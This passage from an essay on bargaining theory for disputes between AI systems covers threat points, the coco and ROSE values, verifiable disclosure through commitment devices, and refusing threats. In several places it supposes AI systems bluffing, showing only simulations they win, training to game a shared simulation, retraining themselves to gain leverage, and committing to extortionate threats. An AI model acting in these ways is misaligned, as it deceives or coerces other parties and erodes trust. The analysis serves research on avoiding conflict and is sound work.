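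The settlements are more relevant to A and B. Among 598 English cases from 1200 to 1250 that mention trial by battle, the parties formally pledged to fight in 226, and champions fought in 123. Leeson argues that once each side knew whom the other had hired, both could estimate the odds and make a deal. Some of the other cases ended because a party died or failed to appear, and the figures include criminal cases, so they overstate how often landowners compromised. In one twelfth-century dispute between a knight and a prior, the exhausted champions sat down mid-fight, and their employers settled. The knight kept the land and agreed to pay the prior 19 shillings a year. The prior did not know that the knight's champion had gone blind during the fight.

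### Why a loser would accept the result

Fearon's puzzle about war also applies to trials of arms. If two states could hold a tournament that gave each the same chance of winning as a war, both would avoid the damage of the war, so why don't they? The main difficulty, as with a lottery, is that the loser can still fight.

The loser of a mock contest has more reason to accept the result if the contest only measures strength and a bargaining rule sets the division than if the winner takes everything. Suppose A and B initially think they are equally likely to win a real fight, and the winner of their mock contest would win a real fight 90% of the time. A real fight would leave 60 of the 120 units, so the loser now expects to get 6 from fighting. It would still prefer that to a mock contest that gives the winner everything. If the systems instead use the new odds to calculate the Nash solution,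 the winner gets 84 units and the loser 36. Even if the loser thinks it was unlucky, it should accept this division as long as it believes its chance of winning a real fight is below 60%.

A mock contest can replace a real one only if it predicts the real outcome and doesn't destroy the strength it measures. Bluffing has to be detectable or leave the bluffer worse off, and the result has to bind both sides. Sparta and Argos had no one to enforce the result, or even to say who had won. When an English landowner lost, the king's sheriff gave the winner possession. The English contest did not need to predict the outcome of a private war between the landowners, because the crown would not let them fight one.

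### Simulating the conflict

AI systems could run a simulated conflict many times, which armies and champions cannot do. With 100 runs, the typical error in A's estimated chance of winning is about 5 percentage points, enough to move the deal by about 3 units. With 10,000 runs, the typical error moves the deal by only 0.3 units.

More runs can't correct errors in the simulator, though. If it leaves out a flaw in B's defences, every run will too. The reaction of a cloud provider or a government may decide a real conflict, and neither AI system can model that reliably. Each system also has a reason to argue for assumptions that favour it.

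The simulated contest may also become a worse predictor of a real fight once the deal depends on it. A gains 0.6 units in the deal for each percentage point it adds to its simulated chance of winning, even if its real chance stays the same, so it has a reason to train for the simulation. Litigants in medieval trials by combat did something similar. The Abbot of Meaux hired seven champions, though only one could fight, to leave his opponent with a second-rate one.

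A system could also run simulations privately and show only those it wins. If A wins 40% of the time, it has a 92% chance of winning at least one of five private runs. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a party that publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and choose which results to reveal. This freedom can hurt the party. If hiding results would be useful and the other side is sufficiently uncertain about how many extra experiments are possible, the party does worse than if it could bind itself to the first experiment. A and B would do better to run the simulation together and fix the number of runs beforehand.

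Even a good test may leave some room for bluffing. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* argues that animal signals need to be honest only on average, so some dishonest signals can persist. An AI system may find a bluff worth trying even if it works only occasionally, as long as the downside is small.

### Inspection and hidden weaknesses

A simpler method is for the systems to inspect each other. When a party can prove how strong it is, the other party may also learn from its silence. For example, B's chance of winning might be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and B can prove which. If it is 0.6, B proves it, because A would otherwise assume something lower. Silence then means 0.2 or 0.4, so B also proves its chance if it is 0.4. Only the weakest version of B then has any reason to stay silent, and A knows this. Economists call this process unraveling.

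Unraveling can break down if proof takes a lot of resources to produce, if A isn't sure that B can provide it, or if it would also reveal something else about B. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries about to go to war over territory. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is weak or strong. The second also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors sent to assess its army would find out which.

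Suppose a sneak attack on the second country's weak point gains the first country 10 and costs the second 20, while an attack on the wrong place costs the first country 15. With an even chance of guessing right, the first country would lose 2.5 on average, so it doesn't attack. If an inspection revealed the weak point, it would attack and gain 10. The second country therefore refuses the inspection unless proving its strength would improve its deal by more than 20. Without an inspection, if the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and a strong opponent goes to war.

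Disclosing evidence can also weaken a party's bargaining position without exposing it to attack. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers settings in which a party that reveals its situation can expect to be offered only the least it would accept. In some equilibria, a party that can disclose evidence ends up worse off than if it could not. If B proves that it expects exactly 36 units from a fight and A can make a final offer, A will offer barely more than 36.

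### Disclosing information on conditions

One optimistic argument is that advanced AI systems could avoid these problems. Even if they want different things, they could come to agree on every question of fact, including how a war between them would go. They could then divide resources according to the expected result and share what the war would have destroyed. If A has a secret advantage, B can commit in advance to giving A a larger share if an agreed check confirms it. But B can already infer from A's request for a check that there is something to look for. A must also trust B to keep its promise once B knows the secret.

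DiGiovanni and Clifton show how binding commitments could solve the second problem. In their model, each party submits a device, such as a computer program, that can respond to the other party's device. The device reveals its owner's private information only if the other device is the agreed one, which will reveal its own owner's information and carry out the agreed division. Otherwise, the device withholds the information and punishes the other party. In the example of the two countries, the second can then show its strength to the first, which has bound itself not to attack the weak point.

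Their main result is a folk theorem, which describes all the outcomes that rational players could sustain. An outcome qualifies if it is possible and if each party, knowing only its own private information, expects at least as much as it would get under the harshest punishment the others could impose. A party that deviates receives that punishment, so it gains nothing by deviating. These outcomes include efficient ones that avoid war. Because parties can prove their private information, an agreement does not also have to give them no reason to lie about it. That was a requirement in an earlier model by the economist Françoise Forges, in which parties could make conditional commitments but could not prove their private information.

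The theorem allows many deals. If open conflict were the worst punishment in the compute example, any division that gave A at least 24 units and B at least 36 could qualify. A harsher punishment would widen this range. The systems would still need a way to choose among these deals.

The assumptions are demanding. The parties must start with the same beliefs about what private information each might have. They can withhold information but can't forge it, and each must be able to read the other's device and rely on it to act as written. They need a shared source of random numbers that both trust, but not a mediator. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the necessary transparency and ability to commit, and they present the result as an ideal to work towards.

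They also design a program that doesn't require an exact copy of itself on the other side. It simulates the other program to check whether it would disclose and cooperate, and if so, does the same. To stop two such programs from simulating each other forever, each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. This makes them slightly exploitable. If the probability is 1%, a party can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by deviating, or 2.4 units if that payoff is 120. The design also prevents a program from detecting how deep it is in the chain of simulations, because otherwise it might cooperate only when simulated.

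Reading a system's code can expose its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from that information, or sending copies of both systems into a secure box. The copies would inspect each other and report only what their devices had agreed to disclose. If one tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Both systems would have to trust the box, and each would still have to prove that it would actually run the code it shared. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) cautions that revealing source code may be impractical and that different parties' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton similarly warn that separately trained neural networks may not be able to understand each other's commitments.

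### Agreeing on the odds and fighting anyway

Two sides that agree on the facts can have reasons to fight other than a coming shift in power. McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai (2014) argue that fully informed litigants can have good reason to go to trial, because a ruling can secure property rights and prevent expensive disputes later. Their experiments supported this.

A similar calculation could lead A and B into a conflict. Suppose they split 120 units a year equally for ten years, and each spends 10 of its units a year on defence against the other. Peace then gives each of them 500 units over the decade. If they fight instead, the conflict destroys half of the first year's supply, but the winner takes everything that remains, no longer needs defences, and ends up with 1,140 units. At even odds, each expects 570 units from fighting, so each prefers it to peace even though they agree about the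 odds. If each could verify that the other had stopped arming, both could drop their defences, and peace would give each of them 600 units.

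## The threat point, where each side chooses the harm it would do

The threat point is the pair of payoffs the two sides would get if talks failed and each did what it had planned in order to get a better deal. These plans can differ from the conflict fallback, which assumes that each side would fight to win. For example, a party that only wants a better deal could plan to wreck as much of the other side's property as possible.

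### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

"What happens if the talks fail" can mean what each party would do in its own interest, how a war would end, or the harm each party would choose as a threat. To see the difference in the compute example, suppose A's defences have cut B's chance of winning a war to 0.4, and A can defend itself but can't attack. Without a deal, B can leave A alone, go to war, or wreck A's machines from a distance. Wrecking them would destroy 60 of A's 70 units and use up 10 of B's 30.

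| What B does without a deal | No-deal payoffs (A, B) | Nash deal (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves A alone | 70, 30 | 80, 40 |
| Fights to win | 36, 24 | 66, 54 |
| Wrecks A's machines | 10, 20 | 55, 65 |

If the talks failed, B would do best by leaving A alone. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because neither party would gain by changing only its own action. War is the expected conflict outcome, and B would lose 6 units by starting it. Wrecking A's machines would be the worst of the three outcomes for B, but threatening to do so gets B the best deal, because it moves the difference between the two fallback payoffs furthest in B's favour. The threat point is therefore (10, 20).

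Some of these outcomes can coincide. In the original example, B stood to gain from a war, so war was both the equilibrium and the conflict outcome. If each side could force a war with fixed payoffs, each could guarantee the difference between the two sides' payoffs that war produces, so the threat point would lead to the same deal as the conflict outcome. The threat point matters when a party can choose how to hurt the other, not only whether to fight.

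### Nash's two-stage game

Nash's barter example left out harm, but Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations where threats matter. His game has two stages. In the first, each party declares what it will do if there is no agreement, and the two declared actions determine the fallback. In the second, the parties choose the Nash solution for that fallback. Both can foresee the second stage, so each chooses its threat to improve its own share of the agreement.

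With transferable payoffs, A still gets half the total plus half the amount by which its fallback payoff exceeds B's. Threats don't change the total, so A wants that gap to be as large as possible and B wants it to be as small as possible. This makes the first stage a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved that every finite zero-sum game has a value, which here is the gap that A can guarantee on average and B can prevent A from exceeding, if necessary by choosing actions at random. The two-stage game therefore has only one deal, even if several pairs of threats lead to it.

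The threats also have to be binding. Once the talks had failed, B would rather keep its 30 units than wreck A's machines and be left with 20, so the threat gives B no leverage if A expects it to change its mind. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten included this condition in their 1972 definition, which Kalai and Kalai (2011) quote in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*. Under that definition, a bargain has "variable threats" if each party can choose a form of retaliation and commit itself to using it, and "fixed threats" if the situation itself determines what the parties get without a deal.

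Treutlein concludes that the threat point may be the wrong fallback for bargains between people, to the extent that they can't bind themselves in this way. But Abreu and Pearce (2015) find in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two parties meet repeatedly and can sign contracts.

### A team game and a contest

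A shortcut makes the threat-based deal easy to work out. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates it with two hot-dog vendors who must each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second $1. If they go to the same place, they share its customers equally.

| Daily profit (first vendor, second vendor) | Second at airport | Second at beach |
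|---|---|---|
| First at airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| First at beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and make $400 in total. They could make $680 if the second vendor went to the airport instead.

Kalai and Kalai split every cell into two parts. One is the average of the two profits, which both vendors receive as if they were a team. The other is half the difference, which one vendor wins and the other loses. For example, (600, 80) is (340, 340) plus (260, −260). In the same order as the table, the first vendor's payoffs in the two games are:

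Team game: 80, 220; 340, 200

Contest: 40, 20; 260, 100

In the team game, the best result is 340 each. In the contest, the first vendor does better at the beach wherever the second goes, so the second limits its loss to 100 by going there too. The first vendor's value is 340 + 100 = 440, and the second's is 340 − 100 = 240. To reach these values, the first vendor works at the beach, the second works at the airport, and the first pays the second $160.

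The pair (440, 240) is the cooperative-competitive value, or "coco value". Nash's two-stage game produces the same deal. The threats lead to (300, 100), and splitting the remaining $280 equally adds $140 to each side. Neither vendor has to plan anything spiteful in this example, because each would go to the beach for its own profit anyway. With transferable payoffs, rival solutions proposed by Howard Raiffa and by Selten give the same answer as Nash's.

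The calculation involves finding the cell with the largest total and then solving one zero-sum game. Standard methods do both in polynomial time, so the work grows fairly slowly with the size of the table, and even thousands of actions per side are manageable. A Nash equilibrium is generally harder to find, and a game may have several. For two parties with known, transferable payoffs, a deal based on the harm each would choose can therefore be easier to calculate than one based on what each would do for its own good.

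### Large stakes and unknown payoffs

The subtraction makes sense only if payoffs are transferable over the whole range of outcomes. That assumption is reasonable for a day's hot-dog profits, but Kokotajlo's doubt about the largest bargains applies here too. An AI system that would shut down without its last 10 units may value them far more than an extra 10 when it already has 100.

Nash's two-stage game can handle such cases, but the parties have to solve for the threats and the deal together, and there is no simple formula for doing so. The rival solutions also no longer give the same result, so two systems could each use a respectable method and arrive at different deals.

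Unknown payoffs cause a separate problem. Kalai and Kalai extend their value to parties with private information, but only if the relevant facts can be checked after the game. This covers a private weather forecast but not someone's private enjoyment of a painting, and an AI system's values may be similarly hard to check. They also point out that the theory is unsuitable for zero-sum games such as chess, where a best strategy exists but nobody can compute it. Two advanced AI systems looking for ways to damage each other would probably face a problem more like chess than a choice between a beach and an airport.

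### More than two parties

With three or more parties, some can join forces to threaten the rest. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) builds on Harsanyi's work to extend the two-party rule to this case. It treats each possible group as one player and everyone else as a second player. The two players compete over the difference between their total payoffs, and the value of that contest measures the group's threat power. A party's share is calculated by averaging the threat power of all groups of the same size that include it, then averaging those results over all sizes.

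Suppose three systems each get 1 unit if the first approves a project and 0 if it doesn't. On its own, the first system can keep the others from getting ahead by blocking the project, so its threat power is 0. With one partner its threat power is 1, and with both it is 3, the whole output. The first system's share is the average of these three numbers, 4/3, and the other two systems get 5/6 each. The right to block therefore raises the first system's share by a third, from 1 to 4/3.

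In Kohlberg and Neyman's earlier *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), a regulator has the same power over a very large number of people, and the position is worth about a quarter of their output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42% of output. If approval from either one is enough, the figure falls to 8.5%, because neither can stop the project alone.

The rule also accounts for the harm a threat would do to the party making it. If the regulator expects punishment worth a fraction c of the output it blocks, the value of its position is multiplied by (1 − c)². An expected punishment equal to half the blocked output therefore reduces the regulator's share from 25% to 6.25%.

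An older method, due to Lloyd Shapley, does not account for what a player would lose by carrying out its own threat. In one two-player example, self-interested play gives the first player 1 and the second 5. The first player can also reduce both to 0, and the threat-point rule then splits the 6 units equally. If carrying out the threat would instead leave the first player at −1, the split becomes 2.5 and 3.5. Shapley's method gives the first player 3.5 in both versions, because it counts both the most that player can secure for itself and the most harm it can do, even though each requires a different action.

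The calculation quickly gets harder as parties are added, because each new party doubles the number of possible groups. Twenty systems can split into two opposing camps in more than half a million ways.

### Paying not to be hurt

Suppose Alice can pay Bob but has no other way to affect him. Bob has three actions.

| Bob's action | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| His own favourite | 5 | 10 |
| The helpful one | 15 | 8 |
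| The harmful one | −20 | 9 |

The helpful action produces the largest total, 23. If the fallback is what Bob would do for himself, Alice starts from 5 and Bob from 10, and they split the surplus of 8 equally. Alice pays Bob 6 to take the helpful action, which leaves her with 9 and him with 14, so both are better off than if they had not met.

With the threat point, Bob commits to the harmful action, which would put him 29 ahead of Alice. He then gets (23 + 29)/2 = 26 and she gets −3. Bob still takes the helpful action, but Alice now pays him 18 for it, which leaves her worse off than if Bob had ignored her and done as he liked.

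If Bob finds an action that would leave Alice with −200 instead of −20, he gets 116 and she gets −93. Bob never carries out the threat, and the available total is still 23. He can keep raising his share this way as long as Alice has more to give up.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, argues that the coco value encourages everyone to invent nastier weapons. Diffractor blames one of the conditions behind the value, that an extra option can never leave its owner worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can expect the other to give way. If that driver gets a steering wheel, the other can reasonably demand that they take turns swerving, so the extra option leaves its owner worse off. By the same reasoning, Alice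 might compensate someone who could not avoid hurting her but refuse to pay Bob, who could choose something else.

Diffractor prefers a fallback in which each side's no-deal action is a best response to the other's. If the talks collapse, each party will then want to carry out its action, whereas a party that chose its action only to frighten the other side will wish it had chosen differently. But many games have several such equilibria, and the parties would have to agree on one. Several researchers have since looked for other rules that would make threats unprofitable.

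One commenter replied that an agent free to choose its whole policy in advance may have good reason to choose "never swerve", and that this choice is real. The commenter also noted that an equilibrium fallback gives parties a reason to change their preferences before they bargain. If Bob altered himself so that the harmful action was worth 11 to him instead of 9, it would become his favourite action. The fallback would then be (−20, 11), and Bob would get 27 without making any threat. An AI system might be able to change its preferences by retraining itself, though few people can change what they enjoy.

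Extortion is harder to define here because, as Treutlein notes, the line between extortion and fair trade depends on which default one assumes. Measured from (5, 10), Alice's payment of 6 buys help and her payment of 18 is mostly ransom, but both payments look like bargains for her when measured from (−20, 9). The philosopher David Gauthier rejected the threat point as a starting place for a fair agreement.

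### Agents that never meet

Treutlein asks which fallback suits agents that are too far apart to communicate but reason alike, so that each treats its own choice as evidence about the others' choices. These agents never negotiate, so "no agreement" has no obvious meaning. The natural candidate is the Nash equilibrium, which is how they would act if their choices were unrelated.

Bargaining from the threat point can leave a party worse off than not cooperating at all. In Treutlein's example, both parties get 3 in the non-cooperative equilibrium. The second party can instead choose an action that gives the first −3 and itself 2, and these become the threat-point payoffs. The parties can't transfer payoffs, but they can randomise between outcomes. From this threat point, the Nash bargaining solution gives the first party 2.5, less than the 3 it gets in equilibrium, and the second 4.75. If they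 had bargained from the equilibrium instead, both would have got 4.

Treutlein argues that rational agents should refuse to give in to threats, and that threats seem even less relevant between agents that never meet. But he also proves that the threat-based deal can be consistent with how these agents reason, because each party can hold beliefs under which playing its part is the best choice.

The equilibrium fallback has a different weakness when there are more than two parties. Suppose three parties get 5, 5 and 15 in equilibrium. The first two can get 8 each by pursuing a goal they share, which leaves the third with 5. No outcome gives the first two 8 each and the third 15, so any deal that protects the third party's equilibrium payoff gives the first two a reason to leave. Treutlein suggests setting each party's fallback payoff to the best it could get if the others formed whatever groups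 were worst for it but still acted efficiently for their own members. A party could then lose out because others preferred to work together, but not because they wanted to hurt it.

### Threats that nobody is bound to carry out

*Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024) tested what a destructive threat is worth when the person making it can back down. Pairs of people had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens by exchanging proposals. If they failed, each received a known amount between 30 and 60 tokens that varied by round. In some versions, one player could then press a red button that reduced the other's payoff to 0 and their own to 9. Players changed partners every round and learned nothing about button use until the end, so nobody could build a reputation by pressing it.

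A player who cares only about money would never press the button. To explain why someone might, Heinicke and colleagues assume that players also care about their share of the combined payoff:

utility = (own share)^θ × (own payoff)^(1 − θ)

Here θ runs from 0, for a player who cares only about money, to 1, for one who cares only about coming out ahead. Pressing the button gives its owner 100% of a very small total. If failed talks would otherwise leave the owner with 30 tokens and the partner with 60, the owner prefers the button once θ exceeds about 0.52. If the owner would instead get 60 and the partner 30, θ has to exceed about 0.82. The model also allows for impulsive mistakes, which are more likely when the resulting loss is smaller.

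Consistent with that pattern, players used the button more often after failed talks when the ordinary fallback favoured their partner. But 85% of players who had the button never pressed it, and more than 97% of encounters ended without its use. In most scenarios, players overestimated how often it would be used.

The button lowered the pairs' combined payoffs by more than 3%. Players without it earned considerably less than in the version where nobody had one, but players with it did not generally earn more. Pairs reached more agreements with the button, mainly in rounds where they would have been better off disagreeing. In one version, the owner had to activate the button first and could do so during the talks as a warning. This helped owners against unusually stubborn partners, but not overall.

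Nash's theory predicts that owners would gain a lot if they could bind themselves to press the button. With a fallback of 60 for the partner and 30 for the owner, the owner's share of the 100 tokens would rise from 35 to 54.5. Owners in the experiment could back down, and they gained far less on average. The experiment is weak evidence about AI systems that can make binding commitments, but it suggests that destructive options can do damage even when they are poor bargaining tools.

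### Proving the harm, and preparing for it

The threat point may be easy to compute for two systems that know each other's options and payoffs, but it is hard to verify. B gains by exaggerating the damage it could do and understating what it would lose by carrying out the threat. A gains by claiming that the damage would hardly matter to it. B could prove its power by demonstrating it, but doing so on A's machines is an attack, and doing so on a dummy target may show A which weakness to fix.

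The threat point rewards extortion, since each side picks its harm for the effect on the deal. It does discourage threats that would hurt the threatener more than the victim, because they would lower the threatener's share. That is a weak safeguard when a system can damage the other with little harm to itself. Each system also has a reason to arm, as it does under the conflict fallback.

In theory, neither side carries out its threat, but if talks sometimes fail by accident, the threat point makes those failures far more destructive. In this section's version of the compute example, failed talks leave 100 of the possible 120 units if B leaves A alone, but only 30 if B has bound itself to wreck A's machines. With a 10% chance of failure, the threat raises the average loss from 2 units to 9. B would still make the threat, because B averages 60.5 units with it and 39 without it. Even if 70%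 of talks failed with or without the threat, B would do slightly better by threatening.

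## Bargaining rules meant to make threats unprofitable

Threats are profitable under the threat point because each unit of harm B can credibly threaten is worth half a unit of compute to B. The rule could be changed so that threatened harm no longer affects the deal, or the threatened party could refuse to give in. Researchers interested in advanced AI have explored both ideas, mostly outside academic journals.

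### A rule that ignores harm buttons

In 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction") to replace the coco value, the threat-based deal that Kalai and Kalai calculate. The proposal is original research published on an internet forum, and Diffractor was unsure whether it was the final answer.

Its main requirement is threat resistance. Suppose each party gets buttons that destroy part of another party's payoff. A party can press a button alongside any other action, without reducing its own payoff. A rule is threat-resistant if adding these buttons never changes the deal, however much they could destroy. The coco value is not threat-resistant.

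The simplest case is the earlier one in which Alice can only pay Bob. His favourite action gives her 5 and him 10, the helpful one gives them 15 and 8, and the harmful one gives them −20 and 9. Under the ROSE value, Bob gets the most he could get without any payment, and Alice gets the rest of the largest available total:

Bob: 10

Alice: 23 − 10 = 13

Alice pays Bob 2 to take the helpful action, and she would pay the same amount if the harmful action left her with −200 instead of −20.

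Diffractor objects to the more obvious remedy of starting from Bob's favourite action and splitting the surplus equally, because a tiny change in Bob's preferences can then greatly change the deal. If the harmful action became his favourite by a hundredth of a unit, his share would jump from 14 to about 26.5. Under the ROSE value, it would rise only from 10 to 10.01, so an AI system would gain little by retraining itself to enjoy hurting the other side.

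### Why the one-sided case has only one answer

Diffractor proves that, when Alice can only pay, no other rule meets five conditions:

- Each party gets at least what it can guarantee itself.
- Duplicating an action that Bob already has changes nothing.
- The parties leave no gains unused.
- Extra actions never make Bob worse off.
- The rule is threat-resistant.

Diffractor rejects the condition about extra actions for games such as Chicken. The condition is easier to accept here because Alice has no actions she could use to exploit Bob's new options.

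The proof starts with an artificial game in which Bob has only two actions, the helpful one and an invented one that gives Alice 13 and him 10. Bob can guarantee himself 10. Alice can guarantee herself 13 by refusing to pay, since neither action gives her less. The largest total is 23, so the deal must give Alice 13 and Bob 10.

If Bob then gains buttons that can destroy any amount of either party's payoff, threat resistance means that the deal stays the same. Returning his favourite and harmful actions doesn't change the deal either, because they duplicate results he could already produce with the invented action and the buttons. Destroying 8 units of Alice's payoff gives (5, 10), the result of his favourite action, and destroying 33 of hers and 1 of his gives (−20, 9), the result of the harmful one.

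Finally, removing the buttons and the invented action leaves the original game. Bob has lost options, so he can't get more than 10. His favourite action still guarantees him 10, so he gets exactly that. No gains go unused, so Alice gets 13.

The proof is sound, but Bob gets nothing for helping, because Alice gets all 8 units that his action adds to the total. One reader of the post objected with an example in which Bob is a baker. He has spent $1 on ingredients and baked a loaf, which he can give to Alice or throw away. Neither option is worth anything to him, so under the ROSE value Alice needs to pay him only a cent.

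The reader's solution is for Bob to phone Alice before he bakes. He still has his dollar then, so she has to promise him $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want bread, she can promise $1.01 either way, or $2.02 only if she wants it. This works only if Alice can commit to the payment in advance. Bob would also be safe if he could sell the loaf to someone else for a good price. Economists call Bob's problem the hold-up problem. Under the ROSE value, an AI system would have little reason to build something that only one other system wanted, unless the two agreed on the payment first.

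### When both parties can act

If both A and B have actions to choose from, the ROSE value depends on how well each could do by moving first. Suppose A commits to an action and B then responds in its own interest. A can pay B just enough to choose the response with the largest total payoff instead. For any action that A might choose, this leaves A with

(largest total B's response can produce) − (most B could get for itself)

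Let sA be the largest such amount over all of A's possible actions, including random mixtures of them. Let sB be the same for B, and let T be the largest total the two could produce together. The ROSE values are

A: T/2 + (sA − sB)/2

B: T/2 + (sB − sA)/2

This is the formula for the Nash deal with sA and sB in place of the fallback payoffs. It also gives each party's average payoff if a coin toss decides who moves first. If A moves first, A gets sA, and B proposes the best joint plan and keeps the remaining T − sA. If B moves first, B gets sB and A keeps T − sB.

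A button that destroys B's payoff doesn't help A here. Pressing it lowers the total and what B could get for itself by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

The example of the two hot-dog vendors shows how the calculation works. If the first vendor commits to the beach, the second would earn $100 by going there too. The first vendor pays the second $20 to go to the airport instead, leaving the first with $580 and the second with $100. If the second vendor commits to the beach, the first would earn $300 by joining it there. The second can pay the first vendor $60 to go to the airport instead, and keep $140. The first vendor therefore offers to guarantee the second vendor $140 if they use the most profitable arrangement, with the first at the beach and the second at the airport, and keeps the remaining $540.

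The average of the two cases is $560 for the first vendor and $120 for the second, while the coco value gives them $440 and $240. Neither vendor could make a spiteful threat, so the ROSE value can change a deal considerably even when there is no extortion to prevent.

With more than two parties, each party gets a random place in the order. Diffractor first tried treating each possible group as one large player, as the coco value does, but this failed in an example where one of the parties is a bomb that will destroy a shared house unless someone puts a dollar into it. Any group that includes the bomb has to pay the dollar, so the bomb makes almost every group worse off. Its share comes out close to −1, although it could get 0 by exploding. Ordering the individual parties instead gives each at least what it could guarantee itself.

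The calculation is manageable for two parties with short lists of actions, since finding sA takes one routine optimisation for each response B could make. But ten parties can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and each order requires a series of nested optimisations. A random sample of orders would give a good estimate if the result for a single order were quick to compute, but Diffractor knew of no efficient way to compute it.

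The ROSE value is also less certain to be the right rule once both parties can act. Diffractor later reported a uniqueness proof for two parties, modelled on the one-sided proof, but did not find it entirely satisfying because its conditions were not obvious enough.

### The fallback as a limit on demands

The ROSE value gives the fallback a smaller role when two parties negotiate a deal that either can refuse. The fallback only limits what each can demand, because neither can insist on a deal that is worse for the other than the fallback. Once the fallback is too bad to limit these demands, making it worse has no effect.

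Suppose A and B both lose all their compute and get shut down if they fail to divide the 120 units. To B, being shut down is no worse than having no compute. A considers it as bad as losing another 50 units, so the fallback is (−50, 0). The Nash solution gives A only 35 units and B 85, because shutdown is worse for A. The ROSE value gives them 60 each, because B can demand at most all 120 units, however much A fears shutdown, and A can demand the same from B.

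Every ROSE solution to such a bargain is at least as good for both parties as a coin toss in which the winner gets its favourite deal among those the loser would not refuse. Diffractor calls the average result of this toss the random-dictator point. In the shutdown example, the winner would take all 120 units, so each party would get 60 on average. The Nash solution is worse for A than the toss. The toss gives the parties no reason to lie about which deal they like best, since a party that lied and won would get a deal it liked less.

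When a party is risk-averse, both sides can do better than the toss. In the earlier tariff example, the toss would produce a tariff of 0 or 1. A risk-averse candidate country values that gamble no more than a guaranteed tariff of one quarter, while the European Union values it as much as a guaranteed tariff of one half. Both therefore prefer any guaranteed tariff between one quarter and one half to the toss. The ROSE solution is four ninths, which is better for the candidate than the Nash solution of one third.

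However, some bargains have more than one ROSE solution, so the parties would still have to choose among them. Diffractor gives an example with three, all better for both parties than the coin toss. Diffractor also has not proved that a ROSE solution always exists for games in general, where payoffs may not be transferable.

### Threats with an "unless"

The buttons in the threat-resistance condition do the same damage whatever the other party does. In most real threats, the threatener promises to do harm unless the other side gives in. Diffractor acknowledges that such conditional threats can still benefit the threatener under the ROSE value.

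In the last version of the compute example, A holds 70 units and B holds 30. B can wreck A's machines, which would leave A with 10 units and B with 20. Without the weapon, A could get 90 by moving first and leaving B its 30, and B could get 50 by moving first and leaving A its 70. The average of these two outcomes is 80 for A and 40 for B, the same as the Nash deal based on current holdings.

B can commit to wrecking A's machines unless A accepts 10 units. If B moves first, it then gets the other 110. A can still get 90 when it moves first, so A's average falls to 50 and B's rises to 70. B would gain nothing by committing to wreck the machines whatever A does, because that would leave only 30 units in total.

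That is worse for A than the deal of 55 and 65 based on the threat point. The threat point includes the 10 units that B would lose by carrying out its threat, but the ROSE calculation leaves them out.

The ROSE value protects A against threats of extreme harm better than the threat point does. Suppose B could do something to A that was as bad as losing all its compute and another 200 units. With the threat point, B could take all 120 units. Under the ROSE value, B would get 120 by moving first and 30 by moving second, for an average of 75. This is only 5 units more than B would get with the ordinary threat. Diffractor explains that the gain from these threats is proportional to what the threatener can extract, not to how much they would hurt.

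If both systems had such weapons, each could demand everything when it moved first and would average 60. This removes the advantage of having the worse weapon, but each system still has a reason to acquire one. Diffractor later reported finding another rule that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats but still needed a lot of work.

### Which actions count as threats

A rule that ignores conditional threats is hard to design because many acceptable commitments have the same form. A reader of Diffractor's post gave the example of a burglar who could steal the reader's gold and make better use of it. The reader can make the burglary much less attractive by defending the house, but if the rule ignored that defence as a threat, the burglar could take the gold for nothing. Under the ROSE value, the burglar gets the gold but pays as much as the reader could have made from it, which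 the reader thought reasonable.

The test for extortion is whether the threatener would have a reason to do the harm anyway. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is not committing extortion, since it wants its money back. A robber who threatens to blow up a bank unless it pays him is committing extortion. By the same test, so is a bank that commits to blowing up its own vault if anyone robs it, though many people would call that deterrence. They sympathize with the bank because it has a right to the money, which is a judgement about the starting point.

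Applying the test also requires knowing what the threatener wants, because a threatener that can hide its reasons can make extortion look like ordinary self-interest. The philosophy paper *Is that a threat?* distinguishes conditional, categorical and covert threats, and considers how threats relate to what people know or believe about each other's payoffs.

### Refusing every threat

A party can also try to stop threats by making it known that it never gives in to them. If Bob knows that Alice won't give in, he gets 9 from the harmful action but 10 from his favourite, so he has no reason to threaten her. Some researchers expect highly capable AI systems to adopt this policy, and therefore to make few threats against each other.

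The policy doesn't determine which side is making the threat. In Chicken, each driver can commit to going straight and regard the other's refusal to swerve as a threat. If both do this, they ignore each other's threats and crash. The ROSE value avoids this by averaging over who moves first, although the two drivers can't both move first.

The same problem arises outside Chicken. A target wants to commit to refusing whatever the threatener does, so that the threatener gives up, while the threatener wants to commit to threatening regardless, so that the target gives in. Which of them succeeds has to depend on some advantage one side has over the other. Potential targets might help each other resist, for example, but a threatener might be able to commit before its target does.

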